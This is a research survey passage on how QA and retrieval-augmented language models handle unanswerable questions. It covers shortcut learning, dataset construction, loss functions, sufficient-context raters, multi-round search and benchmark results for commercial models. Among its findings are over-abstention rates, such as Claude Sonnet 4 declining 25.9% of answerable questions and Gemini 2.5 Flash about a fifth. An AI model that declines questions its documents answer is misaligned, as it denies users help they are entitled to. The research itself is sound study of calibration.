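| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

The drop to 1.1% suggests that the model learned a shortcut. A random passage shares far fewer words with the question than the original passage does, so a rule such as "answer if the passage contains the question's main words" gets almost every training example right. The model can therefore do well in training without learning anything more demanding. The rule fails when a passage is on topic but doesn't contain the answer.

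Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, had already seen signs of this habit in BERT models trained on five datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions. They measured overlap as the share of a question's words that also appear in the passage. As overlap rose, more of the models got answerable questions right, and fewer abstained on unanswerable ones.

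Word overlap cannot explain the 68.1%, since those passages are not about the question. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, in which the model tends to extract an answer it has already learned. They tried a third set of passages, which discuss the question and then mention the answer without connecting the two. T5-XL extracted the correct answer from 70.7% of them. When the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same type, the model extracted the replacement 60.2% of the time. So familiarity seems to add about ten points, and most of the effect seems to come from the passage containing any answer of the right type.

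The 98.0% on random passages fits poorly with the 27.7% in *DisentQA*. Abdumalikov and colleagues found that counterfactual examples did not affect abstention, whereas in *DisentQA* they accounted for nearly all the difference in it. Model size may be one reason for the discrepancy. In the two-answer variant without counterfactual training, a T5 with 770 million parameters abstained on 63.8% of random passages and the 11-billion version on 35.6%. The training procedure may be another reason, because Neeman and colleagues trained each model only once and chose which checkpoint to keep mainly by its accuracy on answerable questions. Neither paper tests these explanations.

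The near-perfect scores in the table's second row also call for caution, because ChatGPT wrote the test passages. The King Joffrey passage names no actor, so a model can reject it just because it offers no candidate answer. Search results rarely lack candidates altogether. An automatic check found that ChatGPT included the required words about 96% of the time, but this can't establish that a passage lacks the answer. More seriously, ChatGPT wrote no passages that contain the answer, and the paper gives no accuracy on answerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything would score 100% in every column.

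### Why real searches go unanswered

Natural Questions contains unanswerable questions that nobody designed. Annotators read the Wikipedia page that Google returned for a query and marked a paragraph that answered it, if there was one. TyDi QA applies a similar procedure to questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote because they wanted to know the answer. Asai and Choi (2020) report in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* that 50.1% of Natural Questions items and 59.9% of TyDi QA items in the training data are unanswerable. They and their annotators examined 800 of these unanswerable questions to find out why they had no answer.

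| Reason for the "unanswerable" label | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages |
|---|---|---|
| The page lacks a simple fact | 25% | 50–74% |
| No single paragraph gives the full explanation | 20% | 0–11% |
| The answer combines several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 0–32% |
| The question is vague or malformed | 38% | 2–14% |
| The question rests on a false premise | 3% | 0–6% |
| The page does contain the answer | 8% | 1–18% |

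Only the first row clearly consists of questions the document cannot answer, such as when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD, paired with a page that doesn't give the date. The second and third rows depend partly on a rule that the answer must come from one paragraph. The largest group in Natural Questions consists of queries that are hardly questions, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album".

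This mixture creates its own shortcut. Asai and Choi trained a classifier that saw only the question. It sorted answerable from unanswerable questions with 72.7% accuracy on Natural Questions, where always guessing the more common class would score 58.9%. On SQuAD 2.0, such a classifier scored 63.0% against a baseline of 50%. Systems that also saw the document reached 82.5% on Natural Questions and 94.1% on SQuAD 2.0. So the misleading questions in SQuAD 2.0 are hard to recognise from their wording alone, but easy for a strong model that also sees the paragraph.

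Among real search questions, those about missing facts are harder to judge than malformed ones. On Natural Questions, the system that saw the document misjudged 24.1% of the questions whose page lacked a simple fact, compared with 7.2% of the malformed questions. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", it answered Billy Joel with high confidence because the page said that "My Life" is a song by Billy Joel.

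In *CLAPNQ*, Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues paired each of 2,391 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions with a random passage from the question's Wikipedia page, so the passage is usually on topic but unlikely to contain an answer. On the test portion, GPT-4 abstained on 22.2% of these questions and Mistral 7B on 16.3%, while a small T5 model fine-tuned on *CLAPNQ* abstained on 86.8%. Some of GPT-4's answers may have been right, since the researchers found that the random passage occasionally contained an answer.

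The fine-tuned model abstained well only when it saw one passage at a time. When Rosenthal and colleagues gave it three retrieved passages instead, abstention fell to between 44% and 47%, depending on the search system. Part of that drop is justified, because retrieval sometimes finds the missing answer. For five of ten such questions sampled, human raters judged that the three passages included a relevant one. Training on retrieved passages brought abstention back above 80%, but one of the models trained this way answered only a little more than half of the answerable questions.

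### From misleading questions to search-style ones, and back

Training on misleading questions is easiest to compare with training on search-style ones when both sets share the same answerable questions. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, automatically built a search-style counterpart to SQuAD 2.0. For each SQuAD 1.1 question, they retrieved the ten other paragraphs that best matched its words, which gave 975,520 candidate question-paragraph pairs. They trained six readers, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, and kept the pairs that at least two of the six tried to answer. A final filter removed pairs whose paragraph probably contained an answer, leaving 50,404. Three experts checked a sample of 100 and found 6% answerable.

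The table shows the average scores of six readers after training on SQuAD 2.0 or on this new set, SQuAD AGent. On unanswerable questions, F1 is the percentage on which a reader abstains.

| Test questions, F1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD AGent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 49.4 | 81.4 |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable | 60.6 | 78.7 |
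| SQuAD, answerable | 84.6 | 87.0 |

Training on one kind of unanswerable example mainly prepares a model for more of the same kind. SQuAD AGent prepares models better for the real searches in Natural Questions, but scores on that test varied widely among the six models, with a standard deviation of about 13 points for each training set.

Tran and colleagues misspelled up to four words in answerable SQuAD questions. The F1 of a RoBERTa reader trained on SQuAD AGent fell from 88.6 to 34.5, while the F1 of one trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 86.1 to 56.8. They leave the cause open. One possibility is that retrieved paragraphs often lack a key word of the question, so readers learn to treat a missing word as a reason to abstain, and a misspelled word is also missing from the paragraph.

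SQuAD 2.0 seems to teach models to look for contradictions. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) added a sentence to SQuAD paragraphs that nearly repeated the question but contradicted it. For example, one question asks for the body of water to the east, and the added sentence names one "found to the not east". The real answer was still in the paragraph, yet the average F1 of models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 83.3 to 29.7 on answerable questions. Tran and Kretchmar say these models tend to abstain at any sign of contradiction. Models trained on SQuAD AGent had a smaller but still large drop, from 86.2 to 42.8, so the weakness is not unique to training on misleading questions.

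Questions that a text neither answers nor contradicts caused errors even when the text was very short. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, built a test called ACE-whQA from single sentences about events. If the sentence says that John was born in New York, "Where did John marry?" is a competitive question, because the sentence contains a place that could pass for the answer. "When was John born?" is non-competitive, because the sentence contains no time. A large BERT reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 78.4% of SQuAD's own unanswerable questions, but on only 20.8% of the competitive questions and 28.5% of the non-competitive ones.

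Sulem and colleagues then trained the reader first on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Abstention rose to 46.4% on competitive questions and 75.6% on non-competitive ones. When they reduced the MNLI labels to "contradiction" and "no contradiction", abstention reached only 26.0% and 47.2%. Much of the gain therefore appears to come from the separate label for pairs that are neither entailment nor contradiction, which is consistent with SQuAD 2.0 alone teaching too little about absent answers.

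### A loss function that can reject every span

Tran and Kretchmar trained the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on SQuAD 2.0, five times each. The models averaged 76.1 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and 47.3 on SQuAD AGent's. For RoBERTa, the gap grew over three passes through the training data because the model got worse at search-style questions as it got better at misleading ones.

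They thought the standard loss function was partly responsible, so they replaced it. A BERT-style reader gives each token *k* (a word or piece of a word) a start score *sₖ* and an end score *eₖ*. Training raises the softmax probability of the correct start and end. For an unanswerable question, the standard method treats a special marker at the beginning of the input as the answer, so the reader learns to pick the marker's position instead of learning that every position is wrong.

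1. For an answerable question, the first part of the loss stays the same. For an unanswerable one with *n* tokens, the target probability is 1/*n* for every token, so training favours no position.
2. Equal probabilities are not enough, because softmax ignores the overall level of the scores. A second part therefore judges each token separately. It converts a score *x* into σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), which lies between 0 and 1. The target is 1 for the correct start and 0 for every other token.
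3. A token with target 0 adds −log(1 − σ(*x*)) to the loss, which is 2.13 for a score of 2 and 0.0003 for a score of −8. In an unanswerable passage every target is 0, so training pushes every score down. End scores get the same treatment.
4. The total loss is twice the first part plus the second.
5. When answering, the reader finds the span with the highest *sᵢ* + *eⱼ* and abstains if that sum is negative.

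Tran and Kretchmar combined this loss with a change to the data. They gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second, synthetic answer, so that models could no longer rely on each question having at most one answer.

| Test questions, average F1 | Standard loss | New loss | New loss and synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
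| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |

The new loss function accounts for most of the gain on search-style questions. The synthetic answers mainly protected readers against the misleading added sentences, and without them the new loss function gave no protection. Together the two changes lowered scores on answerable questions by 4.9 points. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, the gain on unanswerable questions offsets this drop, and the standard and changed readers both score about 79.7 F1. If only 5% of the questions were unanswerable, the standard readers would score about 82.9 and the changed ones about 78.5.

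The method did little for transfer in the other direction. Readers trained on SQuAD AGent scored 78.8 on its unanswerable questions and 27.4 on those in SQuAD 2.0. With the new method, they scored 85.3 and 34.1, so the gap stayed at about 51 points.

### Two results that seem to conflict

In the T5 experiment of Abdumalikov and colleagues, adding SQuAD 2.0 negatives to the training data raised the abstention rate for on-topic passages from 1.1% to 99.9%. But the models that Tran and Kretchmar trained on the same negatives abstained on fewer than half of the search-style questions. The experiments differ in their test passages, models and mix of training data, and neither varies these one at a time.

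The test passages probably explain much of the difference. SQuAD AGent is hard because its filter kept pairs that BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT readers had tried to answer, and Tran and Kretchmar tested the same three families. Tran and colleagues also used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions come with retrieved paragraphs that do not answer them. Readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 86.3% of questions with two such paragraphs chosen at random, but on only 59.0% of those that had passed a similar filter. This agrees with Rajpurkar and colleagues' finding that automatically made negatives are easy to identify, as long as they aren't filtered for difficulty. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, though, because SQuAD 2.0 readers also did poorly on ACE-whQA and the unanswerable part of Natural Questions, neither of which went through this kind of filter.

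The T5 score may also overstate the model's ability to abstain. Abdumalikov and colleagues describe adding unanswerable SQuAD questions and mention no answerable ones. If they added only unanswerable ones, every SQuAD paragraph in training was labeled "unanswerable", and every answerable question came with a passage from Natural Questions. The model could then have learned to abstain on any passage that did not look like Natural Questions text, including everything ChatGPT wrote. Abstention stayed below 99% only on the random passages, which do come from Natural Questions. That fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

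Model type is another possible explanation. T5 writes the word "unanswerable", while the other readers choose a position in the text. The new loss raised abstention on SQuAD AGent by 14.4 points with the same training questions, so the way a reader expresses abstention clearly matters. The pretrained model matters too. With the standard loss, RoBERTa abstained on 57.8% of the competitive ACE-whQA questions and SpanBERT on 24.2%, although they were only about five points apart on SQuAD 2.0, but neither this comparison nor the one between losses involves T5.

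Combining sources may also help, because random passages teach a model to check the topic and misleading questions teach it to check the details. This is plausible but untested. The simplest next step would be to run the T5 models on SQuAD AGent and on ChatGPT passages that do contain the answer. Testing the mixture itself would require training the same model separately on random passages, on SQuAD 2.0 questions, and on both.

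### Negatives for current models

Unanswerable examples made with random passages are still the easiest for recent models. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares several ways of choosing ten passages that do not support an answer. The four models it tested abstained 95.0% of the time on random passages. They abstained 74.0% of the time on passages from BM25, a standard keyword search, and 73.8% and 76.8% of the time on passages from two systems that search by meaning. A test built only from random passages would therefore overstate by about 20 percentage points how often these models abstain when a search returns relevant but insufficient passages.

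Newer benchmarks try to produce that harder situation. *RefusalBench* (2025) samples 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly, then alters the items so that the models should decline to answer. Because the models could answer the originals, a failure on the altered version is easier to attribute to the alteration. An expert checked 180 alterations in each of the benchmark's two parts and accepted 93.1% in one and 88.3% in the other.

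In *DeclineCraft*, a language model first writes a short scenario from three random passages of the old Minecraft wiki, then adds a question about a fact that appears only in the newer pages. The scenario leads the search step back to those old passages, and at least one of them was among the five retrieved for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers compared three language models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

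Training sets have moved in the same direction. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses several retrieval systems to build examples for answering and for abstaining, with no manual labelling. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the passage in a negative example in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They trained small classifiers to predict, from the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B, whether a passage answers a question. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their real SQuAD 2.0 passages, and the other on the same questions with the passages deleted. Everything else was identical, and they adjusted both versions' probabilities afterwards on the same real examples.

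Training with real passages instead of blanks reduced how often the classifiers misranked a pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, from about 7.7% to 5.3% for Qwen and from 9.6% to 6.6% for Gemma. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to decide which of the models' answers to withhold, real passages raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 3.99 points for Qwen and 1.93 for Gemma. The gain came from letting more correct answers through, but more unsupported ones also got through. Deleting a passage also changes the length of the input. On a second dataset, RepLiQA, even a classifier that only counted words did better after training with real passages, so part of the benefit there doesn't come from understanding the text.

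The share of negative examples in training matters as well as their kind. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents. Its developers varied the share from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. With too few negative examples, the model gave plausible but unsupported answers. Above 26%, it began to abstain on many questions that its documents did answer. The best balance was at 22%.

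## Google's sufficient-context study and why more documents brought fewer abstentions

In a working RAG system, nobody has marked which retrieved passages contain an answer. A search for the running time of the Apollo 11 film might return the library's notice, a review and a price list, and the system has to judge whether any of them gives the running time. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google, had a language model make this judgement. They used its labels to study what other models do when the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question.

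### What makes a context sufficient

The supplied text, or context, is sufficient if its information yields some plausible answer to the question. An answer is plausible if it could answer that kind of question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Apart from the treatment of contradictions, this is close to the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions.

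Earlier checks tested for entailment, which is whether the text supports a known answer. This requires an answer key, which a live system does not have. The tests for entailment and sufficiency can also give different results. If a web page wrongly lists a film's start time as 8 p.m. and the answer key has 7 p.m., the page does not entail the key's answer, but it is still sufficient because a reader can get a definite answer from it.

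In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text says "Ali lives in Paris". This context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, because no train runs from Texas to Marseille. An entailment checker given the answer "France" might well accept the first version. Readers may combine facts from the text as long as they don't invent the links between them. For example, they can't tell where Bob was born if the text says only that his mother was born in New York. They can if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

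To test automatic raters, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They made the set difficult by including contexts that were closely related to the question but lacked the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example, agreed with 93.0% of the labels. A model trained to check entailment agreed with 82.6%, and a program that looked for the known answer's words in the text agreed with 80.9%, even though both, unlike Gemini, were given the answer to each question. Because the sample was small, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

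### What happened to abstention

The researchers then tested several 2024 models on three datasets. FreshQA pairs questions about facts that change over time with hand-picked web pages. MuSiQue has questions that require two to four linked facts, and HotpotQA mixes such questions with simpler ones. When the models received retrieved text, abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

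Fewer abstentions are an improvement if the documents contain the answers. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents comes from FreshQA, where the rater judged 77.4% of the contexts sufficient, but the paper doesn't say which questions its percentages cover. If the 18.6% abstention rate with documents covers all the FreshQA questions, Gemini got about 78% of them right and only 3% wrong, which would be a success for retrieval. If it covers only the 102 questions with insufficient context, Gemini answered about 41% of them correctly and 40% wrongly, after abstaining on all of them when it had no documents.

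Claude's figures support the second reading. According to the paper's breakdown, Claude answered between about 51% and 64% of the questions in each dataset correctly, so it cannot also have abstained on 52% of them. Google's later summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), makes this kind of comparison openly for Gemma, a smaller model. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may simply be harder, since retrieval had already failed on them.

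Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident and therefore more likely to answer, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that relevant text supplies candidate answers, as when T5 extracted any name of the right type from a passage. In the legal study that compared random passages with search results, models abstained far more often on the random passages, which supports this second explanation. A direct test would add irrelevant text to questions that a model declines to answer without context.

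The 115 hand-labelled items give a clearer picture, because there the split between sufficient and insufficient does not depend on an automatic rater.

| Share of questions | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
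| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All four models abstained on at least half of the items with insufficient context, and three of them gave wrong answers to more than a third. There were only 52 such items, so each accounts for about two percentage points.

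### "Answerable" questions whose documents fall short

The 500 MuSiQue questions came from the dataset's "answerable" subset, and each had 20 passages chosen by the dataset's makers. The rater still classified 55.4% of the questions as lacking sufficient context. The researchers had limited each context to 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

The 55.4% figure may be too high. None of the 115 items used to check the rater came from MuSiQue, and a rater that misses one link in a chain of four facts will mark a sufficient context as insufficient. GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions that the rater marked as insufficient, but only 23.1% of the items that people marked as insufficient. We would expect a gap like this if the rater had rejected many good contexts, though the gap does not prove it because the questions differ. Missing evidence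 was already a problem in TriviaQA, where between a fifth and a quarter of the questions that a person checked lacked it.

Training items labelled as answerable whose documents lack the answer could do more harm than ordinary answerable ones, because they reward the model for unsupported answers. A training set with only answerable questions never rewards abstention either, but it pairs every answer with evidence. Nobody appears to have tested directly how much this matters. The test would need two training sets of equal size with similar questions, one with sufficient documents and one without. HotpotQA could supply some of the material, because the rater found sufficient context for over 88% of its training set but only 44% of its development set.

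Models that answer from memory can also learn to state things they have no basis for. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on facts new to a model made it overconfident, and proposes filtering out such examples. Those models had no document to check, so the result may not apply to models that do.

### Teaching Mistral to say "I don't know"

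The closest thing to a test is an experiment in the appendix of *Sufficient Context*. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with their documents, separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained three versions. For the first, they used the answers given in the dataset. For the second, they replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know". For the third, they replaced 400 answers with the same phrase, but only where the rater had found the context insufficient.

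| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, no fine-tuning | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| Documents, no fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the given answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random items | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
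| "I don't know" for 400 insufficient items | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

The top two rows complicate the claim that documents replace abstentions with errors. On MuSiQue, documents reduced Mistral's wrong answers as well as its abstentions, and on HotpotQA abstentions rose slightly.

Fine-tuning on the given answers removed abstention completely. Many of those answers probably had no support in their documents, so the model may have learned to give unsupported answers from these mislabelled items. But training only on answerable questions might also remove abstention, and the experiment can't separate the two effects without a version trained on sufficient contexts.

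The "I don't know" examples were supposed to make the model abstain more. The model trained with them did abstain more than the version trained on the given answers, but both versions abstained much less than the original Mistral and gave fewer correct answers.

The way the researchers built the training sets may explain much of this. They took 2,000 training questions from the HotpotQA development set, where about 56% of questions had insufficient context, which suggests roughly 1,120 such questions in training. Replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know" left about 720 insufficient contexts with a definite answer as the target. Even a model that judged sufficiency perfectly would therefore have seen more examples of answering from insufficient context than of abstaining. The random version gave the model no reason to connect "I don't know" with the document. Joren and colleagues also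 report that training was uneven and that they kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which would tend to favour one that rarely abstains. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what consistent labels would achieve.

### Correct answers without enough evidence

A system could instead leave the model unchanged and withhold its answer whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, but this would also discard correct answers. The larger models were right on 35% to 62% of those questions. On MuSiQue, the rule would discard about 34 correct GPT-4o answers for every 100 questions asked.

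Joren and colleagues examined why models answered correctly in these cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess would often be right. For others, the text gave part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question was which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to recall the role itself. In other cases, the rater was mistaken or the model could have answered without any text.

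The strength of the objection depends on the standard used to judge answers. Under strict grounding, a role the model remembers is still unsupported by the text, so the rule loses valuable answers only when the rater makes a mistake. Joren and colleagues adopt the helpfulness standard, since they define the ideal response as one that combines the text with parametric knowledge. By that standard, the rule also loses value when it discards correct answers the model remembers.

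Their reply is to treat sufficiency as one of two signals. The other is the model's own estimate that its answer is right. For open models, they drew 20 answers to each question and then asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression then combines the signals:

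*P*(wrong) = σ(*a* + *bs* + *ck*)

Here *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, *k* is the model's confidence, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the regression to questions with known results gives the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The system abstains when the predicted risk is above a chosen limit.

Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = −3, and the limit is 0.4. An answer with confidence 0.7 has a risk of 0.25 if the context is sufficient and 0.48 if it isn't, so the system answers only when the context is sufficient. At a confidence of 0.9, the risk with insufficient context is 0.33, so the system still answers. This lets the method keep some correct answers that the simple rule would discard. Lowering the limit reduces coverage and should raise selective accuracy.

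Combining sufficiency with confidence raised Gemma's selective accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% over confidence alone when the model answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset, the gain was over 5% at around 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of questions right and sufficiency had a weight of zero in the regression.

To save computing time, the researchers took the sufficiency label from a smaller rater called FLAMe, which had matched 87.8% of the hand labels. FLAMe processes the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels all of it sufficient if any one chunk is. The label can therefore be wrong when the two facts needed to answer a question are in different chunks. This may partly explain why the signal did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking facts.

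### When models can search repeatedly

Models now often decide for themselves when to search and how many times. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. With search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper also gives these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, which are relative to the starting values.)

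Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. Still, abstention fell in nearly every model, and only Kimi K2's rate rose slightly.

The content of the search results seems to matter more than the act of searching. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every document indicated there was none. The two groups contain different questions, so the documents may not have caused the whole difference. Documents indicating that there was no answer were also rare, making up 13% to 22% of search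 results. Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised average abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the searches seldom ranked them highly. Changing the prompt raised average abstention more, to between 60% and 63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. The changes were instructions or examples that presented abstention as a valid response, or a preliminary check of whether the question had an answer.

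Thakur and colleagues found that a first search had the opposite effect. Across 27 models, some run both with and without step-by-step thinking, one round of retrieval from the old Minecraft wiki raised average abstention recall from 17.1% to 56.4%. The results probably differ because the two sets of questions differ in how a model can tell that the answer is missing. Xie and colleagues asked who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, without specifying the country or the US state. The wording alone shows that something is wrong with these questions, so search results can only distract a model. Copper horse armour sounds like any other item in Minecraft, but the wiki's list of armour includes no copper, which shows that the answer is missing.

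Both groups found that abstention fell as searching continued. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of searching, abstention recall dropped from 56.4% to 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, after one search. After more searches, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes instead. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention, so the amount of text may matter as well as the repeated searching. In Xie and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained less and less as its search limit rose from 0 to 19, although its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

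This is a problem for one practical use of sufficient context, which is deciding when to stop searching. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that searches until the context is sufficient. That makes sense when the facts are scattered, as when one database names a server and another lists its specifications. But if the fact is in neither, each new search brings more related text that the model could mistake for an answer. Thakur and colleagues' prompt asked models whether the context was enough to answer, but not whether they should answer at all, so a better prompt might prevent some of the drop in abstentions.

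### Current commercial models

*DeclineCraft* includes several models from OpenAI and Google but none from Anthropic. The last column in the table gives abstentions on answerable questions after one round of retrieval. Some of these abstentions are justified, because the search missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions.

| | Abstention recall, no retrieval | One round | Up to three rounds | Abstention on answerable questions |
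|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 33.0% | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 4.9% |

With one round of retrieval, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash still failed to abstain on almost three in ten unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on those questions but also declined about a fifth of the answerable ones. Abstention recall was not significantly related to release date across all 27 models, or to size across the 20 whose parameter counts are public. *RefusalBench* likewise found no benefit from size or extended reasoning in over 30 models, and even leading models correctly declined less than half the time when the altered questions came with several documents.

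Claude seems to lean towards caution. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on supplied documents in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also noticed every contradiction between documents and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source. *The RAT* (2026) found similar differences among open models. It estimated abstention rates separately for successful and failed searches, and found that Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 adjusted to a failed search much more clearly than Apertus, a Swiss model.

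Commercial systems that combine search with a model also vary in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system declined 3.3% of questions, Gemini's 0.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 11.1%, while all three were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered. The study appears to come from CustomGPT.ai's own staff. The abstention rates cover all questions, so they do not show how many of the abstentions were correct.

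Anthropic tests its models for a related failure that it calls input hallucination. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, one part of the test uses 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.8%. A missing document should be easier to notice than a missing fact, just as the T5 models in *DisentQA* always abstained on a blank passage but not on a random one. These scores therefore don't measure how well the models abstain when the document is present but lacks the answer.

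*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The models answered from memory, without seeing the papers the questions came from, and could choose to abstain. Replacing the correct choice with another wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. With the correct choice present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for Astra, so models from the same company can abstain at very different rates. The test measures whether a model can tell from memory that every choice is wrong, and a model that does poorly at that might still notice when a paper it is given lacks the answer.

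## Inside ten models that register a missing answer and still give one

The results so far come from what models write. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing a response. If these numbers differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the model answers both, they contain information about answerability that the output doesn't show. Using that information better might reduce unsupported answers without retraining.

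### Reading answerability from hidden states

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, looked for such a signal in Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, models of 11 to 30 billion parameters. They gave the models questions and passages from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and recorded the last layer's hidden state, a list of numbers, at the first token of each response. They trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of those numbers, on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset.

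The table shows how well Flan-T5's responses and the probe identified unanswerable questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall. The last row follows from the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Flan-T5, F1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, ordinary prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Responses, prompt that mentions abstention | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
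| Probe, ordinary prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Abstaining on every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

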